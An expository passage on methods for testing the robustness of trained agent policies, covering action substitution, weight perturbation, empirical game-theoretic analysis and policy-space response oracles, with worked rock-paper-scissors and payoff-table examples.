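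Another response is to sample the substitute from the model's own probabilities, discarding any that have the same effect as the intended call. The resulting actions are plausible and mostly valid, so this method suits studies of a model's own slips. But it gives each model a different test. If one model's usual second choice is to repeat a search and another's is to submit an unfinished form, the first may look more robust even if both recover equally well. Researchers could take every substitute from one reference model, which would make the comparison fairer but the slips less typical of each agent. Sampling also does not represent outside faults well, since a software bug may send a call that the model would almost never choose.

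Perturbing the weights requires no list of actions. It suits faults such as rounding errors, and some developers train agents with noise in the network to handle such faults. But the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much behavior changes. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can change many weights by large amounts without altering any of the agent's choices, while a tiny change can switch the preferred action wherever two actions have nearly equal scores. One could instead measure the noise by the share of states in which the agent's action changes, but the result would depend on which states one sampled.

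Weight noise also changes how the agent responds to its own mistakes. If a noisy agent opens the wrong file and then closes it, the original agent might not have closed it. To test how the original policy recovers, a researcher has to replace the action and leave the weights unchanged.

The size of a deviation must be measured separately from how much it reduces performance. If a deviation counted as small only when it reduced performance slightly, every policy would be robust to small deviations by definition. Garrido-Merchán gives a related warning that players in an approximate equilibrium may have almost nothing to gain by changing strategy even when their strategies are very different from those of any exact equilibrium.

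### Comparing a finite set of trained policies

Researchers can also set aside the full strategy space and study a short list of policies. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work on this approach, which they describe as a cycle:

1. Choose some strategies for each player.
2. Simulate combinations of them and record the average payoffs. The resulting table is the "empirical game".
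3. Solve the empirical game, for instance by finding a Nash equilibrium.
4. Use the solution to decide which strategies to add or which combinations to simulate next.

The list of strategies can be very short. An influential early paper from 2002 analyzed pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents but only three strategies.

Lanctot and colleagues automate the search for new strategies with a method called policy-space response oracles. The method starts with one policy per player that acts at random. In each round, it uses the payoff table to assign a probability to every listed policy, then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against opponents' policies sampled with those probabilities. It adds the new policies to the list and simulates games to fill in the missing payoffs. The table has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each, so four players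 with ten policies each require 10,000 entries.

A list of this kind makes it easy to define a small deviation as a small probability of switching to another listed policy. In training, Lanctot and colleagues use something like trembles over whole plans. They give every listed policy a minimum probability, so that new policies don't become too specialized against a few opponents.

The faster, approximate version of the method made the laser-tag agents much less dependent on their training partners. Pairing agents from different runs led to a loss of 5.5% instead of 34.2% on the smallest map. On the two larger maps, the loss fell from 62.5% to 8.2% and from 71.7% to 15.0%. The agents also trained against a range of policies, so these results don't show how much the minimum probabilities contributed. They show robustness to unfamiliar partners, which may not carry over to mistakes in an agent's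 own actions.

An equilibrium of the empirical game rules out profitable deviations only to policies on the list. To check for an equilibrium, one compares each player's payoff with what the other listed policies would earn, so an unlisted policy could earn any amount without changing the result. Suppose the list for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and scissors. Both players choosing rock is then an equilibrium, because switching to scissors would lose, even though switching to paper would win.

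Solving the shorter game can even select the least stable option on the list. Suppose A beats B by 1 point, C beats A by 10, and B and C tie. If the list contains only A and B, both players choose A in equilibrium. The table shows the players' total gain if each separately switched to its best reply from all three strategies.

| Players' choices | Total possible gain from switching |
|---|---|
| A and A (the equilibrium of the short list) | 20 |
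| A and B | 11 |
| B and B | 2 |

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) gives a constructed example of this problem. In its experiments, players could gain much more in the true game by deviating from equilibria of the empirical game than by deviating from other combinations of the listed strategies.

Adding strategies reduces the problem but rarely removes it. Lanctot and colleagues note that a predecessor of their method, which adds exact best responses from the full strategy space, is sure to reach an equilibrium in two-player games, but in the worst case it must first add every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. In a simplified poker game small enough to check exactly, players could still gain by deviating after the method had stopped making much progress.

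If a new training run finds no better policy, either none exists or the run missed it. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) finds an equilibrium among a few trading strategies in a simulated auction, then trains a new trader from a larger set of strategies to see how much more the trader can earn. Any extra profit shows that the equilibrium fails in the larger game. Finding none doesn't prove that the equilibrium holds there, just as a robot controller that withstands one trained adversary might fail against a stronger one.

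Robustness to trembles also depends on which policies are listed. An agent may cope well with accidental switches to nine listed policies and fail after a switch to a tenth, just as (a, c) passes Selten's test until d is added. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) extends the method to policies that language models write as code. Code is easier to inspect than network weights, which may help researchers see how two policies differ. But the set of possible programs is also too large to list, and an equilibrium among the generated programs may not hold once others are added.
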